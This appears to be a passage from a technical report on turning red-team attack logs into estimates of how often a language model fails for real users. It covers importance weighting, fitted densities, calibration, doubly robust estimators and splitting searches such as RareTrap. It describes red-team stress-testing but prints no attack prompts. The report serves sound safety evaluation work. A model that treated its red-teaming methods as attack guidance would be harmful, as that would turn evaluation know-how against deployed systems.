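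Even if every condition held, a red team would gain very little. Zhou, Hanna and colleagues (2025) show in *Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy* that estimating q has the same effect as adding a prediction of the outcome to the estimator. They expect a substantial gain when average outcomes are far from zero, but a red team's failure rates are close to zero. In the four-kinds example, replacing the true shares with the observed ones lowers the variance by only about one part in 5,000. Nearly all the variance comes from whether a rare failure of kind A or B turns up, which estimating q does not change.

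### How errors multiply along a text

A prompt's log-likelihood is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so errors on individual tokens add up. Suppose q̂ underestimates each token's probability by about 5%, an error of 0.05 nats (natural-logarithm units). Over 60 tokens the error comes to 3 nats, which makes the prompt's weight too large by a factor of e³, or about 20.

| Error per token (nats) | 20 tokens | 60 tokens | 200 tokens |
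|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 7.4 |
| 0.05 | 2.7 | 20 | 22,000 |
| 0.2 | 55 | 160,000 | 2 × 10¹⁷ |

These factors assume that the errors all have the same sign. If the errors were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, 60 errors of 0.05 would typically total about 0.4 nats and change the weight by a factor of 1.5.

Self-normalising does not remove this error, because the factor depends on prompt length. With a constant error of 0.05 nats per token, a 60-token prompt still gets about seven times too much weight relative to a 20-token one.

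The weight of a 60-token prompt stays within a factor of two of its true value only if the systematic error is below about 0.012 nats per token. Language models have had much larger errors. In Deng and colleagues' experiment on news articles, classifier weights improved the model by 0.19 nats per token. The uncorrected model had therefore underestimated the probability of a 40-token continuation of human text by a geometric average factor of at least 1,700.

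For off-policy evaluation, Liu, Raghu and colleagues (2018), in *Representation Balancing MDPs for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, proved how bad this can get. If the estimated probability of each action is off by at most a fraction δ, then over H steps the bias is at most

(1/(1 − δ))ᴴ − 1

times the true value. With δ = 0.05 and 60 steps, that is 21 times the true value. This is a worst case, but they also constructed an example in which the bias does grow exponentially with H, so the exponential is not just the product of a loose proof. In their simulation of an agent moving around a map for 15 steps, an average error of 0.06 in the action probabilities could throw the estimate off by more than 50%. That agent had five actions to choose from, while a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens.

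Those results concern a policy fitted to separate data, but Zhou and colleagues found the same exponential growth when the same data is used for both fitting and estimation. They also found that letting the fitted policy take more history into account lowers the variance in large samples but raises the bias in small ones. A language model conditions each token on all the text before it, so it is at the high-bias end of this trade-off. Their bound on the remaining error contains the factor C²ᵀ, where T is the number of steps and C limits how much likelier any action can be under the evaluated policy than under the fitted one. If C is only 1.2 and the text is 60 tokens long, this factor is about three billion. The actual error may be far smaller, but a bound that large provides no useful guarantee for text.

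### Which way the bias runs

A fitted model q̂ underestimates, on average, the log probability of new prompts from the search, whatever its architecture. This is because the average of log q(x) − log q̂(x) over these prompts is the KL divergence between q and q̂, which cannot be negative.

LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, measured this error against known probabilities. They trained a GPT-2 model on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its output as an artificial language, in which they could compute the exact probability of any sentence. They then trained other models on a million sentences of that language and used them to score 500,000 new ones. The models gave most new sentences too little probability, and the error was larger for rarer sentences. Training on 30 million sentences reduced the error, but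 it levelled off above zero. The missing probability had gone to ill-formed text. When the researchers repeatedly swapped, deleted, inserted or replaced tokens in real sentences, the models eventually overestimated the probability of the altered sentences.

Those models were small by current standards, so the errors may be smaller today. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that scale removes them entirely. It analyses a simplified model that draws tokens from a power-law distribution and goes wrong after producing a token it saw only once in training. More training data helps slowly, because a larger sample keeps adding new rare tokens. The argument concerns generated text becoming less predictable as it lengthens, so it applies only indirectly to the probability of a given prompt.

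What this does to the failure rate depends on which of the two densities is a language model.

Only q is fitted, so each weight is the true one multiplied by q(x)/q̂(x). That ratio tends to exceed 1, so the plain estimate will usually be too high. The self-normalised estimate can be too low, because it divides by the sum of the weights. Everyday prompts dominate that sum, and their weights are the most inflated because they are rare in the search and q̂ underestimates them most. Suppose the weights of kinds A and B are 20 times too large and those of kinds C and D are five times too large. In a typical run, where only C and D produce failures, the plain estimate is five times what the exact weights would give, and the self-normalised estimate is about a quarter of what they would give.

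**Only p is fitted.** With the exact q and full overlap, the plain estimate has expected value Σ p̂(x) f(x), the failure rate on prompts sampled from the user model. This value can't exceed 1, because p̂ sums to 1. It will be too low if failures come from rare but well-formed prompts, whose probability p̂ underestimates, and too high if they come from garbled strings, whose probability p̂ overestimates.

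When p̂ and q̂ are both fitted, their errors partly cancel. A red team's prompts are more typical of the search than of real use, so p̂ should underestimate their probability more than q̂ does, which makes the weights too small. But the red-team log is usually much smaller than the user log, and less training data makes underestimation worse. LeBrun and colleagues also found larger errors for more predictable (lower-entropy) languages, and a repetitive search is predictable. Both effects lower q̂ and so raise the weights, which could end up either too small or too large overall.

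Fine-tuning the same pretrained model on equal numbers of prompts from each side should make the two errors more similar. A team can also measure the error using an attacker model whose token probabilities are visible. It can fit a second model to the attacker's output and compare the probabilities the two models assign to each new prompt, as LeBrun and colleagues did with their artificial language.

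### Memorised prompts

This applies to prompts that q̂ was not trained on. For training prompts, the error tends to have the opposite sign, because training raises their probability above that of similar prompts. If memorisation adds 0.2 nats per token to the log-probability of a 60-token prompt, the prompt's weight falls by a factor of about 160,000.

In the extreme case, a model memorises all n prompts and gives each a probability of 1/n. Each weight is then n·p(xᵢ), and the plain estimate becomes Σ p(xᵢ) f(xᵢ), the total probability that a user types one of the failing prompts word for word. With 220 failures of probability 10⁻⁴⁰ each, the estimated failure rate is 2.2 × 10⁻³⁸.

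Hanna and colleagues show that the same estimator gives the exact answer in a small deterministic world where the records contain every possible sequence of actions, because it can add up all the sequences. A log of prompts contains almost none of the possible prompts, so the variance result depends on in-sample scoring, which a flexible language model makes useless.

At some point in training, the two errors balance. In the robot experiments of Hanna and colleagues, the estimate began too high, because the barely trained network gave the recorded actions little probability, and ended too low as the network overfitted. The error was smallest shortly before overfitting set in. Similarly, after about five passes through the data, LeBrun and colleagues' model gave its training sentences almost exactly the right probabilities while still underestimating new ones. But they could see this only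 because they knew the true probabilities. Hanna and colleagues looked for a stopping rule better than the lowest loss on held-out data and did not find one.

Held-out scoring avoids the problem, and cross-fitting applies it to the whole log by rotating the parts, as for the classifier. The statisticians Delyon and Portier made a related proposal, which replaces the true density with a leave-one-out estimate computed for each sample from all the others. Xi'an, in *importance sampling by kernel smoothing [experiment]*, tried this on a one-dimensional problem.

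### Human red teams

An attacker model can generate as much training data as q̂ needs, but human red-teamers cannot. The log of Ganguli and colleagues is large for human red-teaming, with nearly 39,000 attacks, but they are spread unevenly over twelve target models. One model received 17,739 attacks and another received 1,151.

The uneven spread matters less than it seems for opening messages. Ganguli and colleagues assigned workers to models at random and did not tell them which model they were talking to. A worker's first message could not depend on the model's answers in that conversation, so it is reasonable to fit one q̂ to the opening messages from all twelve groups. At 25 tokens each, these messages would total about a million tokens. That is enough to adapt a pretrained model to the red team's style and topics, but far too few to guarantee an error of 0.012 nats per token.

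Later messages are harder. Most conversations ran for one to four turns, and each message after the first could respond to what the model had said. In principle this is manageable. Write uₜ for the attacker's message at turn t and hₜ for the conversation before it. If users and attackers talk to the same model, the probabilities of the model's replies cancel, and the weight of the conversation is

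Π p(uₜ | hₜ) / q(uₜ | hₜ).

But these attackers chose the more harmful of two replies at every turn, so the chosen replies do not follow the distribution ordinary users would get, and the cancellation fails. Each extra turn also adds tokens, which add more error.

The workers also contributed very unequally: the 50 or so most active averaged more than 600 attacks each, while the other 270 averaged fewer than 30. The search distribution is a mixture of all their habits, but a pooled model learns those of the most active workers best. It will give everyone else's prompts too little probability, which makes their weights too large. If the gap is 0.1 nats per token, a 60-token prompt from an occasional contributor gets 400 times the weight it should, relative to one from a regular contributor. Occasional contributors wrote only a fifth of the attacks, but their prompts could then account for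 most of the estimate.

How to split such a log for cross-fitting depends on what q describes. If q describes this particular team, a worker's other prompts are evidence about that worker's habits and belong in the training data. The split should still keep conversations from the same sitting together, since workers completed them in sets of five and may have reused wording. If q describes people who might be recruited in future, all of a worker's prompts should go in the same part. The weights should use the first definition, because only it matches the sampling that produced the log. The second is useful for comparison. If q̂ gives prompts much lower probability when its training data includes nothing by the same worker, the fit relies on personal style, and the weights of occasional contributors deserve little trust.

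### Counting words instead

A much coarser density needs far less data. Xie, Santurkar and colleagues (2023), in *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling*, wanted to pick training documents that resemble a target collection. They considered importance weights on raw text often statistically intractable, so their method, DSIR, reduces each text to counts of its words and pairs of adjacent words. A hash function sorts these into 10,000 buckets. DSIR estimates the frequency γ of each bucket on both sides by counting, and the weight of a text with zⱼ items in bucket j is

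Π (γₚ,ⱼ / γ_q,ⱼ)^zⱼ.

This method fits a density to both p and q, using a table of frequencies in place of each language model. A 60-word prompt contains 119 words and adjacent word pairs, so 1,000 such prompts give an average of about 12 counts per bucket, though most of the counts come from common words. The method is also fast. Xie and colleagues used it to select 100 million documents from a huge text collection in 4.5 hours on one 96-core machine.

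Xie and colleagues compared DSIR with a classifier on the same features. Models trained on the documents that DSIR selected scored 83.8 on average across eight tasks, against 83.2 for those selected with the classifier's weights. They suggest that densities fitted by counting need less tuning and may work better when the target sample is small. Gu, Chen and Li (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Data Selection Strategies on Language Model Performance*, ran a smaller comparison between densities fitted to word counts and densities fitted to text embeddings. Word counts did better on five of six tasks, although some of the differences were well within the variation between training runs. Gu and colleagues suspect that inaccurate densities made the embedding weights unreliable, so a richer description of the text does not automatically give better weights.

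Neither comparison tested whether the sizes of the weights are accurate. DSIR only needs to favour the right documents when it selects training data, but an estimated failure rate depends on how large each weight is. The formula treats all the counts as independent, even though a word and the pairs that contain it carry much of the same information. If the logarithm of the frequency ratio averages −0.1 per item, a 60-word prompt gets a weight of 1/400 from single words alone and 1/147,000 from words and pairs together. The features are also too coarse to capture much of what makes one prompt fail and a similar one pass, which causes the bias within feature cells described for the classifier.

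A red team could still use DSIR to check its language models, since it takes little compute. Where the two methods assign most of the weight to different failures, people can read those prompts and judge whether users would plausibly write them.

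## Weights that match found prompts to known features of real use

A red team may know a good deal about real use even if it knows nothing about the probabilities of its own search. Calibration weighting, a standard tool of survey statistics, doesn't require a model of the search. It chooses weights so that the red team's weighted prompts match known features of the target distribution, such as the share of prompts that concern medication.

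### Post-stratification and calibration

The simplest version, post-stratification, sorts prompts into non-overlapping kinds whose shares of real use are known. If kind k has share p_k of the target and the red team made n_k attempts of that kind, each of those attempts gets the weight p_k/n_k. In the four-kinds example, a run with the expected number of attempts of each kind gives the exact weights from the earlier table, divided by 1,000 so that they sum to 1. With the four known shares, the average estimate equals the true failure rate, 0.000725, and the method needs no classifier, language model or user prompts.

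Known facts often overlap. A developer might know the share of prompts in English, the share that contain code and the average length, but not how these combine. Write g_j(x) for the value of feature j in prompt x, and G_j for its known average in real use. Calibration looks for non-negative weights that sum to 1 and satisfy

Σ wᵢ g_j(xᵢ) = G_j for every feature j.

Many sets of weights usually match the found prompts to the known features of real use, and statisticians pick the set closest to equal weights. *Pseudo Empirical Likelihood Inference for Non-Probability Survey Samples* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a related version that models each person's chance of joining a survey and tunes the model until the weighted totals equal the known population totals. If the features only record each prompt's kind, both versions reduce to post-stratification.

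Matching averages is enough when the probability of failure is a constant plus a multiple of each feature, a + Σ b_j g_j(x). The weighted average of that probability is then a + Σ b_j G_j, which is exactly the failure rate, whatever the search did. The more the failure probability differs from such a sum, the more the estimate depends on which averages the analyst matched. In the example, an analyst who knows only some of the shares, and weights prompts equally where nothing distinguishes them, gets these estimates in a large run.

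| Known shares | Estimated failure rate | Relative to the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 | 304 |
| D | 0.034 | 46 |
| A and B combined | 0.0035 | 4.9 |
| C, D, and A and B combined | 0.0013 | 1.8 |
| A, B, C and D | 0.000725 | 1 |

The share of kind D alone does little good, because kind C then takes up most of the weight that kind D loses.

Chen, Li and Wu (2018) found the same dependence in real data in *Doubly Robust Inference with Non-probability Survey Samples*. They weighted 9,301 people from commercial survey panels to resemble the US population. In the panels, 42% held a bachelor's degree, against 31% of the population. They first based the weights on age, sex, race, education and similar traits. Adding more variables, including volunteer work, significantly lowered the estimated share of Americans who take part in school groups and service organisations. A red team that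 matches topic and language but ignores wording could also be leaving out a variable that affects its estimate.

Sometimes no weights satisfy the equations. If users' prompts average 20 tokens and the red team never wrote one shorter than 40, no non-negative weights can bring the average down to 20. The analyst can at least see that this has failed. If the red team wrote three short prompts, a solution may exist, but those three will get most of the weight. A kind of prompt that the red team never tried gets no weight, however common it is among users.

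### Where the shares could come from

A developer can find the share of its traffic with each feature by labeling a random sample and counting, though it then has a reference sample and could use a classifier instead. Calibration is most useful to people outside the company. Auditors, regulators and academic red teams will rarely get to read users' conversations, but the developer can give them a table of shares without exposing anyone's messages. The shares could also come from surveys of users or from the breakdowns of chatbot traffic that companies and researchers publish.

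Published breakdowns mostly sort conversations by purpose, such as writing or programming. These categories are useful for studying how people use chatbots, but they may be no better at separating prompts that fail from the rest than the combined share of A and B was in the table.

Small shares are also hard to measure because an automatic labeller's error rate can be larger than the share itself. Suppose a labeller wrongly puts one everyday prompt in 1,000 into kind D. The measured share of kind D rises from 0.0001 to about 0.001, and its contribution to the failure rate rises from 0.00005 to about 0.0005, which makes the estimate 62% too high. Counting more traffic doesn't correct this error. People would have to check the prompts labelled D, which would be quick because about nine in ten would be everyday requests.

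Even perfect shares leave the bias that comes from selecting prompts within a kind because they fail. Calibration shares this weakness with the classifier.

### Known averages from a formula

The facts used in calibration come from data. If someone can write down a formula for the target distribution, they can derive an unlimited number of such facts from it. Liu and Lee's black-box importance sampling builds on this idea.

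Their starting point is Stein's identity. For a smooth density p on continuous inputs and nearly any smooth function g,

E_p[ g(x) ∇log p(x) + ∇g(x) ] = 0,

where E_p is the average under p and ∇ is the gradient, or slope. For the standard bell curve, the slope of log p(x) is −x. Choosing g(x) = 1 shows that x must average zero, and choosing g(x) = x shows that x² must average 1. Every further choice of g gives another quantity with a known average of zero. An unknown constant factor in p makes no difference, because it vanishes from the slope of the logarithm.

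Liu and Lee match all these averages at once with a kernel, a function that scores how similar two points are. From the kernel and the slope of log p they compute a number K_ij for each pair of sample points. The sum

S = Σ wᵢ wⱼ K_ij

then measures how far the weighted averages are from zero, taking the worst case over a large family of functions g. The weights are those that minimise S, subject to being non-negative and summing to 1. This is a quadratic programme, a standard type of optimisation problem with efficient solvers. The proposal distribution q appears nowhere in it.

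The guarantee is that for a quantity h(x),

| Σ wᵢ h(xᵢ) − E_p[h] | ≤ C_h √S,

where C_h depends on h and p but not on the sample. If the points are independent draws from some q that covers the target, and certain averages are finite, the error shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. Under stricter conditions, which include a ceiling on the true importance weights, it shrinks faster, at best in proportion to 1/n. The bound applies to quantities h that belong to the kernel's family of functions. Failure, which jumps between 0 and 1, does not belong to the usual smooth families, although functions in them can approximate it. A red team also has no way to compute C_h, so the bound would not give it an error bar.

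Liu and Lee first tested their weights on a sample drawn from the target itself, a mixture of 20 bell curves in two dimensions. Their weights were generally among the most accurate of the methods they tried. They then corrected the output of an approximate sampler for two regression problems, one with 10 features and 100 data points, the other with 54 features and 10,000 data points. On both problems, their weights clearly improved on the unweighted sample, and weights from a fitted density of q did significantly worse than theirs. Requiring non-negative weights helped most when the sample had fewer than about 1,000 points, as in many red-team exercises.

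The computation grows quickly with sample size. Huang and Joseph (2024), in *Enhancing Sample Quality through Minimum Energy Importance Weights*, report that Liu and Lee's method took 1.3 hours for 5,000 points in 55 dimensions, while their own took six seconds. Their method treats sample points as charged particles that repel each other, and it needs no gradient because it uses only the density and the distances between points. But they have not yet proved that the weights approach the right answer, and distances and densities on a continuous space do not carry over directly to strings of text.

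### Stein's identity for text

Text is discrete, so its distribution has no gradient, and several papers use a substitute. *Stein Variational Inference for Discrete Distributions* (2020) uses the gradient of a continuous stand-in for the discrete distribution and corrects for the difference with weights. *A Kernel Stein Test for Comparing Latent Variable Models* (2019) describes an operator that uses differences between neighbouring values, but it works only for sequences of a fixed length.

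Prompts vary in length, and Baum, Kanagawa and Gretton (2022), in *A Kernel Stein Test of Goodness of Fit for Sequential Models*, worked out a version for that case. Call two strings neighbours if inserting, deleting or replacing one token turns one into the other. For any function g of a string, define

T(x) = Σ b(p(y)/p(x)) · [g(y) − g(x)], with b(t) = t/(1 + t),

where the sum runs over the neighbours y of x. The average of T under p is zero. To see why, multiply the term for a pair x, y by p(x). The factor in front of g(y) − g(x) becomes p(x)p(y)/(p(x) + p(y)), which stays the same when x and y swap places, while g(y) − g(x) changes sign. The two terms cancel, and so does every other pair.

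This needs only the ratio of a prompt's probability to that of a slightly edited prompt, which a language model of users' prompts can estimate. Errors that affect both prompts equally cancel in the ratio. Hodgkinson, Salomone and Roosta (2020), in *The reproducing Stein kernel approach for post-hoc corrected sampling*, extended Liu and Lee's weighting method to general spaces, including discrete ones. They proved that the method can also correct samples from a Markov chain, a process in which each draw depends on the one before, even if the chain settles on the wrong distribution.

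Baum and colleagues used their operator to test whether a model fits a sample, which is less demanding than computing weights. In their language experiment, GPT-2 completed two different openings into questions, adding at most five tokens. Given 50 questions, the test had to detect that some came from the second opening, and it did so better than a comparison based on samples alone. To keep the computation small, they edited only the end of the string and considered 16 likely tokens. A 60-token prompt with a vocabulary of 50,000 has three million possible single-token replacements.

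They also found that the test did not detect a difference in length when the sample's sequences averaged up to 20 symbols and the model's averaged eight. Red-team prompts are often longer than ordinary ones, so weights built on this operator might leave that difference in place. Calibrating the weights on average length would be an easy fix.

A more serious problem is that edits are local. Doubling the share of kind D in the target doubles the probability of every string of that kind, so the ratios between those strings stay the same. The change appears only in edits that turn a prompt of one kind into another. But changing a request for a recipe into an elaborate red-team prompt one token at a time involves passing through garbled strings that hardly anyone writes. Weights of this type could correct for differences in wording within a kind, but they would carry almost no information about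 how common each kind is. In the example, the shares of the kinds account for the entire 300-fold gap between the attack success rate and the failure rate. A sensible combination would take the shares from traffic data and use Stein weights only within each kind.

### Adding a model of failure

All of these methods weight the search's prompts and then average their outcomes. The alternative is to train a model on the red team's results to predict how likely a prompt is to fail, apply it to a reference sample and average the predictions. A doubly robust estimator does both. Let r̂(x) be the predicted probability of failure, z₁, …, z_m the reference sample, and w the weights on the search's prompts, scaled to sum to 1. The estimate is

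(1/m) Σ r̂(zⱼ) + Σ wᵢ [f(xᵢ) − r̂(xᵢ)].

The first term is the average prediction for users' prompts. The second is the predictor's average error on the red team's prompts, weighted to resemble real use. If the predictor is right, its errors average zero, so wrong weights don't bias the estimate. If the weights are right, the second term measures the predictor's bias and removes it. Chen and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the truth in large samples if either the predictor or the weighting model is correct.

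They tested this on an artificial population of 20,000, with a self-selected sample of about 500 and a reference sample of about 1,000. The plain average was 28% too high. The weighted estimate was about 25% too high when the weights left out a relevant variable, and so was the average prediction when the predictor left it out. The doubly robust estimate was off by less than 0.2% in both cases. They did not simulate the case in which both the weights and the predictor were wrong.

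Algebra fills that gap. Let v_k be the total weight on kind k, p_k its true share, r_k its true failure rate and r̂_k the predicted one. If the red team's prompts of each kind fail as often as users' prompts do, the estimate has an average error of

Σ (v_k − p_k)(r_k − r̂_k).

Each term is the error in the weight times the error in the prediction. If kind C's weight and predicted failure rate are each 10% off, the resulting error is 1% of kind C's contribution.

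Large errors multiply in the same way, so combining two models does not protect against error when one is badly wrong and the other is only fair. Suppose the weights triple the share of kind C, from 0.0099 to 0.0297, and reduce kind A's share by the same amount, while the predictor gives kind C a failure rate of 0.03 instead of 0.05. The weighted estimate alone is 0.0017 and the average prediction alone is 0.00053. Together they give 0.0011, which is further from the true 0.000725 than the average prediction alone.

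The two errors also tend to have a common cause. If neither model accounts for elaborate wording, the weights count elaborately worded prompts too heavily and the predictor overestimates the failure rate for users. Both methods then give the same inflated estimate, so their agreement is not evidence that it is correct.

Rare failures are a further problem because doubly robust estimates can be inefficient for very small proportions and can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, as Chen and colleagues warn in a 2025 paper. For example, an average prediction of 0.0005 and an average error of −0.0006 would give an estimated failure rate of −0.0001. Their remedy keeps all weights positive and adjusts them until the weighted sample has the same average prediction as the reference sample. The estimate is then a weighted average of zeros and ones, which keeps it between 0 and 1. In simulations with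 the wrong model for the weights, 95% intervals contained the true value 53% to 74% of the time without this adjustment and 90% to 95% of the time with it. However, the true proportion in the published table was 0.1, about 140 times the failure rate in the example.

Extreme weights still make the second term noisy, as Rafei, Elliott and Flannagan (2022) point out in *Robust Model-based Inference for Non-Probability Samples*. Their data resemble a red team's log. They wanted injury rates for everyone in US traffic accidents, but their detailed records came from trauma centres, which tend to recruit the severely injured. They drop the weighted correction and instead give the predictor each person's estimated chance of selection as an additional input. A red team could likewise use each prompt's estimated log weight as a feature when predicting failure, then average the predictions over users'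 prompts.

Stein weights can also be combined with a fitted outcome model. Lam and Zhang (2021), in *Doubly Robust Stein-Kernelized Monte Carlo Estimator*, show that either one alone can converge more slowly than ordinary sampling when the sample is biased and the outcomes are noisy. Using both restores a faster rate. This is relevant to language models that sample their answers, because their outcomes are noisy, but the estimator again requires the gradient of log p(x).

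### A lower bound from the failures themselves

One result needs no weights and no assumption about the search. The failure rate is the sum of p(x)f(x) over all possible prompts, and no term is negative. Leaving terms out can only lower the sum, so for any set F of distinct failing prompts,

Σ p(x) f(x) over x in F ≤ μ.

It doesn't matter whether people or programs found the prompts, whether the search reacted to its results, or how many attempts went unrecorded. The prompts must be distinct, because counting one twice could push the sum above μ. If the model's answers vary between runs, the red team should estimate f(x) with fresh runs, since the run that put the prompt on the list was selected because it failed.

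If p(x) is 10⁻⁴⁰ for each prompt, a red team would need 10³⁶ distinct failures to show that the failure rate is at least 0.0001. The bound is therefore useful only for short, common messages. For example, if one user prompt in 100,000 is the same greeting, word for word, and the model always fails on it, the failure rate is at least 0.00001.

Weighting sets of prompts can work better than weighting single strings. A language model of users' prompts gives the probability that a prompt begins with a certain phrase. The red team can sample continuations of that phrase from the same model, run the target model on the resulting prompts, and multiply the phrase's probability by the share that fail. The product estimates that phrase's contribution to the failure rate, and contributions from phrases that do not overlap can be added. The lower bound is guaranteed for the true p, but not for a fitted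 p̂. LeBrun and colleagues found that language models overestimate the probability of garbled text, so a list of garbled failures could produce a supposed lower bound that is above the true failure rate.

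## Running a search whose sampling probabilities are recorded

Classifier weights, fitted language models and calibration all compensate for a missing density after the search has ended. A red team can also avoid the problem by designing the search so that every prompt has a known probability, or an exact correction for how the search favoured it. Wu and Hilton point out that any red-teaming method becomes an importance sampling method if the red team can compute the ratios p(x)/q(x).

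Sometimes a search needs only a small change for its log to follow a known density q. In the simplest search by Perez and colleagues, keeping the duplicate questions would have been enough.

A recorded search can also make use of human ingenuity. Suppose red-teamers write 50 briefs, each describing a type of prompt to try. For each attempt, a program picks a brief at random and an attacker model writes one prompt from it without hidden reasoning. The probability of the prompt is then

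q(x) = (1/50) Σ q(x | z),

where z runs over the briefs. A sum of this form was intractable for hidden reasoning traces, but here it has only 50 terms. The plain estimator needs weights only for prompts on which the model failed, so a run with 220 failures takes 11,000 scoring passes. If the attacker model samples from its whole vocabulary, every string has a probability above zero and overlap holds, at least formally.

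Recording q supplies only the denominator of the weight, and the red team still needs p(x). In published work, some researchers therefore choose an artificial input distribution that they can write down. Others fix the prompt and study the randomness in the model's answers, for which the model provides p.

### Importance sampling from an explicit proposal

Wu and Hilton asked how often a random input makes a model choose one particular token next. They tested transformers with one, two and four layers on eight artificial input distributions, such as strings of random English words. The models always chose their top-scoring token, so only the inputs were random. For each model and distribution, they ran about 4.3 billion random inputs to establish the true probabilities, then picked 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method was limited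 to 65,536 model runs, in which plain sampling would produce less than one success on average.

Two of Wu and Hilton's methods were forms of importance sampling, with proposals that favour inputs on which the target token scores highly. One draws every token independently, so q(x) is a product of listed probabilities. It refines its proposal between batches and weights each batch by the probabilities used to draw it. The other takes a random walk through possible inputs, which gives q(x) only up to a constant, but that is enough for a self-normalised estimate. Wu and Hilton compared these with two methods that fit a distribution to the model's internal activity or output scores on random inputs and extrapolate into its tail, without searching for successes.

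Both importance sampling methods beat both extrapolation methods on average, and the simpler extrapolation method barely improved on a constant guess. The independent-token proposal did better on the smaller models and the random walk did better on the larger ones. Wu and Hilton attribute this to more complex interactions between tokens in the larger models. The results were similar on four distributions they had set aside until the methods were final.

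Wu and Hilton scored each estimate in the comparison by its ratio to the true probability. An estimate of zero is infinitely bad under this score, so they first adjusted every method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody has those probabilities in deployment. They also report that, for the rarest tokens, importance sampling over inputs often finds no success and returns zero. Wu and Hilton's study therefore shows that a recorded search can provide useful information about very rare events, but not that its raw estimates are reliable.

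Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to complete answers in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*. Their inputs were school maths problems with blanks for names and numbers, and every way of filling the blanks was equally likely under the target distribution. Their proposal distribution learns which values tend to go with wrong answers and gives them higher probability. The weights are easy to compute because each blank contributes its own factor. If a blank has 50 possible values and the search picks one of them half the time, problems with that value get a factor of 0.02/0.5 = 0.04.

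For one model and template, this method needed 156 times fewer model runs than uniform sampling for equal precision. For another model, it needed only 4 to 16 times fewer, depending on how many answers went into each majority vote. Large gains require concentrated failures, and in the case with the largest gain, a single number was involved in 81% of them. The paper's title refers to 99.999% accuracy, but the measured failure rates were mostly between 0.01% and 0.1%, and Kim and colleagues left out pairs of models and templates with too few failures to measure. Their failure rates are over inputs, but they assume a uniform distribution over filled-in maths templates, which does not resemble real use.

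Kim and colleagues also use defensive sampling, which mixes the target distribution into the proposal. If a fraction λ of the attempts comes from the target, no weight can exceed 1/λ. In the earlier example with four kinds of prompt, the original search had a largest weight of 18, and its estimate had a standard deviation of 0.0013. Replacing half its attempts with random draws from the target lowers the largest weight to 1.9 and the standard deviation to 0.00051. With 1,000 prompts drawn entirely from the target, the standard deviation was 0.00085, so the mixed search is about as precise as 2,800 such prompts.

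Dividing the search by kind can improve the estimate little further. The best division spends 64% of its attempts on everyday prompts and only 0.5% on kind D, which gives a standard deviation of 0.00045. To do much better, the red team would have to predict which prompts within a kind will fail, as Kim and colleagues could with their maths problems.

### Splitting a small probability into larger ones

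Splitting does not require importance weights. It starts with a random sample from the target distribution and moves towards failure in stages, each of which has a probability large enough to measure. It needs a severity score, such as the length of an answer or a judge's grade for harm. If F₁, F₂, …, F_m are successively narrower sets of prompts, defined by rising scores, and F_m is the set of failures, then

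P(F_m) = P(F₁) · P(F₂ | F₁) · … · P(F_m | F_{m−1}).

Suppose the search sets each threshold so that one prompt in ten passes.

| Stage | Where the prompts come from | New model runs | Share that passes | Probability so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whole target distribution | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | Top 10% by severity | 900 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 3 | Top 1% | 900 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 4 | Top 0.1% | 900 | 0.1 (failures) | 0.0001 |

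After the first stage, the search keeps the 100 most severe prompts and uses them to generate 900 more. It makes small random changes to each one and accepts or rejects them by a rule that preserves the target distribution's relative probabilities. It also rejects any change that takes the score below the threshold. The resulting prompts are approximately a random sample from the most severe 10% of the target distribution. The search repeats this with higher thresholds and counts failures in the last stage. The estimated failure probability is 0.1⁴ = 0.0001, from 3,700 model runs.

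Sampling 3,700 random prompts would produce 0.37 failures on average. If the prompts within each stage were independent, the splitting estimate would have a relative error of about 19%, and direct sampling would need about 280,000 runs to match it. The real error is larger because prompts descended from the same survivor resemble one another.

Splitting needs a score that rises before the failure happens, so a pass-or-fail verdict is not enough. Yang and colleagues argue that for events such as an agent deleting important data, learning such a score can be as hard as estimating the probability itself. Its small changes can also keep the search near the first survivors, so that it misses an unrelated group of failures. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, an Alignment Research Center post about Wu and Hilton's study, adds that splitting still has to find inputs that produce the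 event.

Engineers call one version of this method subset simulation. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses it in a tool called RareTrap to measure how often random prompts make a model write at least 20,000 tokens or repeat itself almost endlessly. RareTrap needs only the model's answers, so it also works on commercial models. The target distribution comes from a fixed map that turns random numbers into 40 tokens from the vocabulary of a small surrogate language model.

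Eshra and colleagues report that RareTrap can compute a probability with as few as 200 evaluations, but those cases did not involve splitting. If at least 20 of the first 200 random prompts produced the behaviour, the researchers stopped and reported the fraction, which happened in 16 of 40 tests on open-weight models. Tests that used splitting took between 1,900 and 3,700 evaluations. In one of the longest, the estimated probability of a 20,000-token response from Claude Sonnet 4.6, at high reasoning effort, was 0.000335. In the four settings that the researchers compared with direct sampling, the average of five RareTrap runs fell within the direct estimate's 95% interval. They make no claim about accuracy at much lower probabilities.

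RareTrap's probabilities are over inputs, but its prompts are very different from those of real users. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the RareTrap prompts sent to Claude Sonnet 4.6. The estimates also depend on the surrogate. For Qwen3.8-27B, the estimated probability of extreme repetition was 0.0496 with one surrogate and 0.00088 with another. Eshra and colleagues say that their figures do not estimate how common these failures are in deployment. The figures are still useful for comparing models on the same artificial distribution.

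Parulekar and Liu instead apply splitting to a model's internal activations, so they don't have to search through strings. In Wu and Hilton's setting, when over- and underestimates counted about equally, their method beat the strongest alternative on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. The estimate depends on a distribution they fit to the activations, so it still has the problem of a fitted density.

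### Chances over a model's answers

A model that samples its answers may fail on a given prompt only once in 10,000 attempts. The model assigns an explicit probability to every possible answer to that prompt. If another language model generates the answers, its token probabilities supply the denominator of each weight, so every weight can be calculated. This measures f(x) for that one prompt, not the failure rate μ.

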